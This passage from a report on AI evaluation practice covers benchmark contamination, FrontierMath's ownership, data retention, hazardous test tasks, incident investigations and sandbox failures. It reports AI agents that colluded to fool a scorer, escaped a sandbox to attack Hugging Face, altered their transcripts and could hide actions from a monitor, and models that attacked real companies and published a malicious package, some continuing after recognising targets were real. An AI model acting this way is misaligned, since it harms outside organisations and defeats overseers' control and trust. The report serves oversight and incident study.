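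Another defence is a marker string (often called a canary), a long random sequence that the evaluator puts in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. Evaluators can later check whether a model can complete the string, which would suggest that it trained on the files. But markers work only if developers look for them, and they don't protect questions that someone copies without the marker. A model that can't complete the string may still have trained on the test, because models don't memorise all their training data. Evaluators also have a reason to leave the marker out of their prompts, since it could reveal that the model is being tested.

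Rewording leaked tasks takes less work than replacing them, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. Schaeffer's small models failed as soon as the wording changed. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level on the test. A larger model can apparently use an answer it learned in one wording when it sees another, so an evaluator shouldn't count on rewording to make a leaked task usable again.

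New tasks are less likely to have leaked. The ARC Prize Foundation releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year, and older sets matter less as they become more exposed. But each version has to be calibrated again. The public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 and harder in ARC-AGI-3. When the foundation verifies a submission, it therefore accepts a difference between the public and semi-private scores of 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3.

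A model can be too familiar with a task even if the task is new and perfectly secret. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five types of contamination and argue that secrecy prevents only one, the leak of the task itself. Secrecy doesn't help if the model has read the source material, already knows about the event in a forecasting question, looks up the answer, or has practised on many tasks of the same kind.

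The last possibility came up after Opus 5 did well on ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder, Guanghan Ning found a much smaller improvement over the previous model, Opus 4.8, on Witness, his private benchmark of puzzle games. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though he can't tell from his benchmark what Anthropic trained on. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning.

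### Contracts and the ownership of FrontierMath

Evaluators also rely on contracts. The ARC Prize Foundation signs confidentiality agreements with developers and can bar anyone who breaks its rules from future tests. But an evaluator can punish only the breaches it discovers, and a suspiciously high score may have an innocent explanation. Trask and colleagues add that a contract may not prevent an accidental leak into training data.

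Sometimes the contract gives the developer the tasks. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know the details of OpenAI's involvement. After contributors and researchers raised concerns, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except that it would not receive the solutions to 50 problems still in preparation. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

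Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role publicly, and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. The agreement did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch admitted it should have done so more systematically.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch's team said at the time that the company had promised verbally not to. But OpenAI could see solutions that its competitors could not, so anyone comparing their scores had to trust that promise. The 50 problems without solutions offered only partial protection, because a company that has the problems can hire mathematicians to solve them. Few outsiders could inspect most of the benchmark. Our World in Data counted only 12 public problems when the total was 350.

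Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they take part. Evaluators who accept a developer's money should also get a written agreement that bans the developer from training on the test data. A developer can reasonably pay for a test and even own it, but the evaluator then needs to judge that developer's models on other tasks the developer has never seen.

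### Zero data retention and monitoring for misuse

The ARC Prize Foundation requires zero data retention for its semi-private tasks, which means the developer must promise not to store prompts and answers. An evaluator normally can't verify that the developer has kept this promise, and the developer has a good reason not to make it.

Some attacks become visible only when someone looks at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Suppose a filter stops each variation with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 gets through is:

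1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A filter that examines one request at a time hardly ever fails on a single request, but it would still let most attackers who send a series of them succeed. If the developer keeps the requests, it can recognise the series and block the account.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has kept prompts and answers for at least 30 days on its most capable models, which it calls covered models. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on the first public one, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic would have retained the foundation's private tasks. Some other evaluators also withheld their secret prompts. In July the foundation did test Opus 5, which is not a covered model. By October AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI-1 Verified* showed a verified score of 98.5% for Fable 5, so the foundation had apparently tested it by then.

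By default, Anthropic's employees can't read stored conversations, and a log records when the few approved reviewers do so. The reviewers can't alter this log. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them or its automated safety systems have flagged them. The second exception is a problem for safety evaluators, because a test of biological or hacking skills looks much like misuse. Vals AI, a testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. An evaluator's most sensitive tasks are therefore the ones Anthropic is most likely to store for longer and show to a human reviewer.

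Developers could exempt known evaluators from monitoring, since they are few and have signed contracts, but the exemption would also hide anyone who stole an evaluator's key to a model without safeguards. Developers could instead record only the time and size of each request. This would reveal some thefts without storing any tasks, though METR's experience suggests that a thief can go unnoticed among an evaluator's heavy use.

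Both companies are working on ways to monitor customers without holding their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for zero-retention customers examine each interaction separately. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing it with early customers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and automated systems send limited safety signals to OpenAI. A second version would store the content at OpenAI, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI may still keep images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

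Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a similar plan, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud infrastructure. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic offers eligible customers zero data retention with its Fable models for "their own internal business applications", a phrase that doesn't obviously cover testing by outsiders.

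Either system could resolve much of the conflict if the companies opened it to evaluators. The evaluator would keep its tasks, and the developer would still receive a warning about a suspicious series of requests. But the evaluator would have to secure the logs itself and trust the monitoring software to send back only a warning. The model would also still run on the developer's servers, unless the two sides used a double-blind evaluation, in which the developer doesn't see the tasks and the evaluator doesn't see the weights.

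### Tasks that are dangerous in themselves

A leaked mathematics problem can no longer reliably measure what a model can do, but a leaked task about biological weapons or computer attacks may also help someone carry out an attack. Bucknall and colleagues warn that test sets in areas such as cybersecurity can contain harmful information and that a leak could have large consequences for national security. The answer key may be more dangerous than the question, because experts have to write down which steps matter and what a correct solution looks like so that answers can be marked reliably, and an attacker would find the same notes useful.

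Such a leak also changes what the score means. A model that has memorised the solution to a mathematics problem hasn't become better at mathematics, so its score is misleading. But a model that has memorised how to fix a failed step in making a pathogen can pass that knowledge on to anyone who gets past its safeguards. Its score is still a poor estimate of how it would handle other procedures, but it reflects a real danger on the leaked one, which the leak helped to create.

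The usual defences against contamination do little about this harm. When an evaluator replaces a leaked puzzle, it can publish the old one for others to study, but a retired task about a pathogen stays dangerous, so the evaluator has to keep protecting it or destroy it. A reserve set adds to the hazardous material it has to guard. Secrecy also prevents most outside scientists from checking whether the tasks are any good.

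Evaluators can reduce the danger by testing a harmless proxy, such as a laboratory procedure that requires similar skills but can't produce a weapon. AISI uses proxies where a direct test would itself be dangerous, and says they need careful validation with experts in the field. A proxy does less harm if it leaks, but a model's success on it is weaker evidence that the model could help with the hazardous task. An evaluator that needs stronger evidence has to keep some hazardous tasks and secure them more tightly than an ordinary benchmark.

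## Incident data and findings: what is kept secret and what is published

An evaluator can't keep the facts of an incident secret forever, as it can with a hazardous test task, because the victims, other developers and the public need to know what went wrong. But the evidence that explains an incident often includes the developer's trade secrets, unrepaired flaws, and the private data of people uninvolved in the test.

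### What an investigator receives

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a well-documented example. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, looked together for a way to cheat, and eventually attacked Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI then let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine the evidence on its premises. Their findings appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

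| What an investigator may receive | What it can contain | Who is harmed if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts with raw chains of thought | Each agent's actions and reasoning, including attack methods that worked | The developer, whose rivals could learn from the reasoning; anyone the same methods would work against |
| System logs | The agents' messages, and the names and layout of internal systems | The developer and its suppliers |
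| Unrepaired flaws and working passwords | Instructions for repeating the break-in | The owner of the flawed system and everyone who uses it |
| Victims' data | Private records the agents copied | The victims and their customers |
| Details of the developer's defences | What the monitoring looks for and what it misses | The developer, and anyone an unmonitored agent might attack |
| Interviews with staff | Criticism of the employer, and facts the company has not confirmed | The employees |

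Victims have the least control over their data. The agents shared private records from Hugging Face on their message board, and OpenAI later gave METR a copy of the board. METR may therefore have held Hugging Face's data under terms it had negotiated with OpenAI. Other victims may be in the same position. By early October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised access linked to its systems, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), though a notification doesn't always mean that anyone saw confidential data. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Parties to a lawsuit may therefore also want an investigator's files.

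Details of defences are sensitive because AI agents may read them. The agents in this case had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, but at least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and some developed tools to do it. If a developer publishes exactly how its monitoring works, later models may plan around it in the same way.

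### OpenAI's terms and the evidence it supplied

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

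The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they asked for data and OpenAI decided what to supply. They also couldn't question the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

For the first visit, which lasted two days, OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. Some transcripts were in both sets, so the total was about 1,300. The larger set corrected mistakes. For example, METR had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of the agents' project, but it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds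 of others.

METR also found a way to check whether transcripts were missing. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a powerful check. Suppose a developer had withheld the transcripts of agents that wrote 5% of the messages. The chance that a random sample of 100 would include at least one of their messages is:

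1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

But the check can't reveal messages missing from the board itself, and the copy of the board also came from OpenAI. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained control of the system that held the board. METR saw no agent succeed in deleting a message, but couldn't rule out that one had.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. In about 7% of them, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and it says it might have missed subtler ones. Developers therefore have to protect incident data from the agents under investigation as well as from thieves.

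Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR had AI agents read them, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The agents reading the transcripts made errors, sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view, and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis that people struggled to check. METR couldn't rule out that these agents had lied. Using another company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but few developers would let an investigator send their raw transcripts to a rival.

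### The published report and its redactions

METR reported that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In July, according to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, but METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. This matters for prevention because locking away the answers would do little to stop agents that have already concluded their task is impossible.

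OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some figures, the names of some outside services, and background on how it had trained and used the main model. It also cut part of one agent's name, probably because the name included the agent's budget. METR quoted the models' raw reasoning more than 100 times in its private report. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and labeled the paraphrases. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

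Readers lost less information to these redactions than to the limits on the report's scope. The report doesn't explain how the behaviour arose in training, cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or assess how good OpenAI's safeguards were. Before the investigation, METR had proposed that inquiries of this kind should examine the role of training.

An evaluator may also soften its own report to keep a good relationship with a company, and a redaction notice would not show readers what it left out. METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected how it drafted, edited and negotiated redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. It made a similar admission about its earlier pilot report on four developers, in which it also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

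A second review at OpenAI kept far more secret. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings and the public received a broad summary. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI had good reason to withhold the details of how to evade the monitoring, but hiding the fact that a redaction occurred is much harder to justify, because an attacker can't use that fact.

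### The dispute over who controls publication

Disagreement over what evaluators may publish grew when companies promised to let them work inside the companies. In September Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals. According to one of the sources, they discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

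Anthropic replied that the Reuters report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it didn't want approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither reply flatly contradicts Reuters. Anthropic's leaves room for strict control in some negotiations, and OpenAI's redactions give it a lot of control if it also decides what is confidential.

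Observers from OpenAI's staff had already accompanied the two researchers who tested its monitoring, and the researchers' OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. An observer may prevent someone from copying files, but employees will be more guarded if a colleague is listening. METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies haven't barred whole organisations from working at both. But OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cool-off periods among its protocols, and a long wait would be hard for a small evaluator with only a few specialists.

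The contracts announced since then give evaluators more freedom than Reuters' sources described, but their terms vary widely. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details Transluce's conditions, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's. The table compares them with the terms Reuters reported for Anthropic and those of the two earlier reviews at OpenAI.

| Evaluator and developer | What the developer can remove | Can the evaluator tell readers? | Other limits on publication |
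|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | Any non-public information except general scope and terms | Yes | 30 quotations of raw reasoning |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring system | Sensitive information | Not independently | A broad summary only |
| METR at Anthropic | Narrowly defined material; no veto over findings | Yes, and it can dispute the redaction publicly | None reported |
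| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic must approve publication | Not reported | Anthropic will consider wider rights after the review |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, with the effect on its conclusions | Conditions on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | No results on internal-only models |

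Transluce's last restriction is serious. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and under Transluce's terms METR could have published very little about them. Transluce will still report which access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

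### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him only verbally, and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni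 said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The three dismissed researchers wrote in an open letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 9 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes its statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It said that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations and that it forgives good-faith mistakes.

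OpenAI hasn't published what the three allegedly shared, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets. But employees who deal with evaluators now have a reason to say less than they are allowed to, unless they have written rules about what they may share.

Under OpenAI's November contract with Apollo, Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Requiring confirmation protects OpenAI against one employee's mistake or rumour, but it may also keep a true statement out of the report if the only other evidence is in files Apollo can't see.

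### Embargoed disclosure

Computer security researchers have long had to report dangerous flaws without helping attackers. Their usual method is embargoed disclosure, in which the finder tells the owner first and the public later. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software, and another OpenAI policy covers flaws that outsiders find in its own. Together they show the usual steps:

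1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and writes down its effects, the versions affected and how to reproduce it.
2. A second engineer checks the report.
3. The finder sends it privately to the owner, avoiding public bug trackers.
4. The owner confirms receipt, which OpenAI aims to do within three business days, and judges how serious the flaw is.
5. The owner repairs the flaw while both sides keep the details private.
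6. The finder publishes, usually with the owner's consent.

OpenAI gives itself more freedom to disclose flaws than it gives outsiders. When it finds a flaw in someone else's product, it may in certain circumstances tell third parties or the public without the owner's consent. Outsiders who report a flaw to OpenAI must wait for its permission before disclosing it. Under a 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI aims to give that permission within 90 days, but the finder still may not publish if OpenAI takes longer.

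An embargo suits a flaw in a monitoring system, because the details become much less dangerous once the developer has fixed it. It is less suitable for findings about a model's behaviour, such as the discovery that hundreds of agents will help one another cheat. Nobody can simply patch that behaviour, so an embargo that lasts until the problem is fixed might never end. An investigator can avoid this by publishing a description of the behaviour promptly and keeping the steps of the attack private until the owners of the affected systems have made their repairs.

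### Incident reports in law

Incident reports to governments are mostly confidential too. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect what they learn, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can still exchange information and issue warnings. Independent experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model would fall under these rules, but an evaluator under a private contract with a developer is bound mainly by that contract.

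California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The summary can show whether incidents are becoming more common, but it will rarely give another developer enough detail to prevent a similar incident.

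SB 53 might not cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in. Most of its definition of an incident concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reason for altering transcripts was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. A company's lawyers could therefore argue that the agents hadn't deceived the developer, though others could reply that the scorer was one of the developer's controls.

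The law also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company. An employee who takes the same concern to an outside evaluator such as METR can't rely on this protection, because the law doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients.

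### Possible settlements

The least demanding compromise is to let a developer redact a report as long as the report discloses the redactions. SB 53 already contains such a rule for the safety documents that developers must publish themselves. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Evaluators' contracts could include the same rule. A specific note is useful even when it reveals no secret. Readers of METR's August report know that OpenAI removed background on how it trained the main model, so they can ask for it. They would not know what to ask for if the report had mentioned only that "some information" was missing.

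A note doesn't settle whether the redaction was justified, so someone outside the dispute has to read the original. METR has done this for Anthropic. It received an unredacted version of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in its review (METR, 2026). METR's later review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, drew on five passages that the public version omitted. In both cases METR was judging redactions in the developer's own report. When a developer redacts an evaluator's report, the evaluator is a party to the dispute, so someone else has to judge.

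Transluce can take disagreements to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee is independent of the company's managers, but it is part of OpenAI's oversight structure, so it may not convince people who distrust the company. A government institute such as CAISI might be a better judge, though it also needs the companies' cooperation. Any judge could leak what it sees, but the added risk is small if it sees only the disputed passages and enough context to understand them.

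Fixed publication dates would also prevent a developer from delaying findings indefinitely by asking for more time without ever formally refusing. METR included timely publication in its October proposal. The record so far suggests that a deadline needn't be reckless. METR published its Hugging Face report 44 days after the end of the period it had investigated. The summary of the monitoring review came out 72 days after the tests ended, within the 90 days that OpenAI's own policy once aimed for. A contract could set a 90-day limit for findings about behaviour and allow an extension only for technical details that would help someone exploit an unfixed flaw. It would also have to cover models that stay internal, because a deadline that ran from public release, as it often could for an ordinary pre-release test, would never arrive for a research model like the one that led the Hugging Face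 attack.

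## When the evaluator's test environment fails

To measure how well a model can hack, an evaluator gives an AI agent a computer and tells it to break into another one. For this the evaluator needs a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent's attacks can't affect anyone outside. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had attacked real organisations from sandboxes run by one evaluator, Irregular. The sandboxes had internet access by mistake.

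### What isolation has to guarantee

A sandbox has to keep secrets in, including test tasks, keys and the model's answers. It also has to keep the model away from anything real, such as other people's websites and accounts. A control that does the first job may be useless for the second. An egress cap of 1 GB a day makes stealing a large model's weights very slow, but an attempt to log in to a website takes only about a kilobyte, so the same cap allows:

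10⁹ bytes ÷ 10³ bytes = 1 million login attempts a day

To protect outsiders, the evaluator has to restrict where data can go as well as how much can leave. It blocks every outside address except those on a short allowlist. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends allowing only the model's own API and keeping the API keys outside the sandbox so that the agent can't take them.

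Test runs also have to be isolated from each other. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case from UK AISI's tests in July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Another company's model had left the token where anyone could read it.

### The incidents in Irregular's environments

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were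 online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Four of the six runs involved a fictional company whose name matched a real web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

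The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion in all four of its runs but continued. An evaluator can't count on a model to stop itself, so the sandbox has to block access to real systems even if the model keeps going.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the attacks at the time, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't either. Anthropic later admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had ended. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If a reviewer reads a random tenth of the runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the six is:

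1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

For a sample of one in a hundred, the chance is about 6%. The reviewer would also have to spot an attack on a real target among thousands of attacks on fictional ones. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in such a test, and that the incidents usually began hundreds of turns into a run.

Even Anthropic's large review missed a case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that in August the company found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* puts the total at seven runs, all in environments built by the same partner.

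The other developers have published much less. OpenAI said that its model exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name, and found and used credentials for operating the site. Meta said that its model exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, according to a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google said that Gemini cracked a password at one company and used login details from public repositories at the other two. Google said that Gemini stopped each time once it identified the services as real.

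| Developer | Where the test ran | Why the model had internet access | Outside organisations reached, by the developer's account | Who found the problem | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular | By mistake | Three, before the fourth incident came to light | Anthropic, from 23 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular | By mistake | One website | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
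| Meta | Irregular | By mistake | One | Irregular, by its own account | 5 August |
| Google | Irregular | By mistake | Three | Irregular, by its own account | 18 September |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | UK AISI | On purpose | Real accounts and online services; AISI found no harm | AISI's monitoring, on 28 July | 4 August |

The first four rows add up to eight organisations, but the true number could be smaller, because Irregular says different models attacked the same domain. It could also be larger, since the sum leaves out the fourth Anthropic incident and most of the systems that ran the malicious package. Irregular has not given a total.

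### Which cases share a cause

Irregular says that all of its clients' disclosures refer to one underlying issue. Constantin (2026) accepts this in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* and concludes that the affair is mostly about managing a supplier, and much less about four companies losing control of four models. This is right about the internet connection. Every model in an Irregular test could reach real systems because somebody had misconfigured the environment, and none had to break out.

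Irregular goes further and traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", the one with the unlucky company name. But Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The name explains why a model attacked that company, but not the PyPI package or the scan of 9,000 targets. Anthropic's account is more convincing because it describes all three incidents in detail, while Irregular's describes mainly one. If Irregular had only changed the name, the other two incidents could have happened again.

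Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar criticism in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He said that several incidents with the same root cause are still separate incidents. He also noted that Irregular blamed the name clash on human oversight, the domain being obscure, and new domains appearing all the time, without saying which applied here. Checking names again before each run would help most with new domains. If the first check missed an obscure domain, an identical second check would probably miss it too.

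UK AISI's case had a different cause. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access so that agents could fetch tools, as a human attacker would. In its prompt, AISI named systems that were out of bounds but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project, which the project's maintainer refused. AISI needed clear limits and monitoring rather than a check that the sandbox was sealed, because the internet access was intentional. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, whereas the mistakes at Irregular went unnoticed for months.

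In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sandbox that was meant to be closed. Checking the settings wouldn't have revealed that flaw. An evaluator can find such flaws only by attacking its own sandbox, and even then it won't find them all.

### What the companies changed

In its response on 4 August, OpenAI mostly set out plans. It said it would review how it identifies high-risk tests, how it decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and how it sets expectations for isolating, monitoring and stopping tests. It also promised clearer rules on who reports an incident to whom.

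Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. In its post of 31 August it admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. By then it had resumed the tests and had asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. For any evaluator that wants this work from Anthropic, they are close to an entry requirement:

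- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before testing starts, the model itself tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. If it gets out, it has to stop and report.
- The evaluator confirms that each task can be solved, because agents that face a broken task often look for another way to finish it.
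- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, alerts a person if the model leaves the agreed scope, and ends the exercise.

Anthropic also wants prompts to give instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of making claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the sandbox turns out to have internet access, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model reason to think that any real website it finds is part of the simulation.

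Irregular disabled the affected test, reviewed its logs and added safeguards. It says it is expanding manual review and setting up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each test's setup with its clients, recheck environments before each run, and agree in advance on how to share transcripts and other evidence. These measures address real failures, but Woodward pointed out that Irregular had not named anyone responsible for the measures or given outsiders a way to verify them.

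Irregular and Anthropic both think some tests need internet access to be realistic. Anthropic will consider allowing that access for unreleased models if Anthropic and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. AISI's experience supports this condition and shows how often the monitor might have to step in.

### Checking the sandbox before each run

Irregular says that clients typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for checks. An evaluator can handle this by testing each new version of its environment at length, including the model's supervised attempts to escape, and running a short automatic check before every run. Taken together, Anthropic's and Irregular's lessons suggest four steps:

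1. A program inside the sandbox tries to connect to several harmless outside addresses. Every attempt should fail, and each should set off an alarm. This tests the monitor as well as the network.
2. The program compares every fictional name and address in the task with real ones.
3. It confirms that the intended target is running and that the task can be solved.
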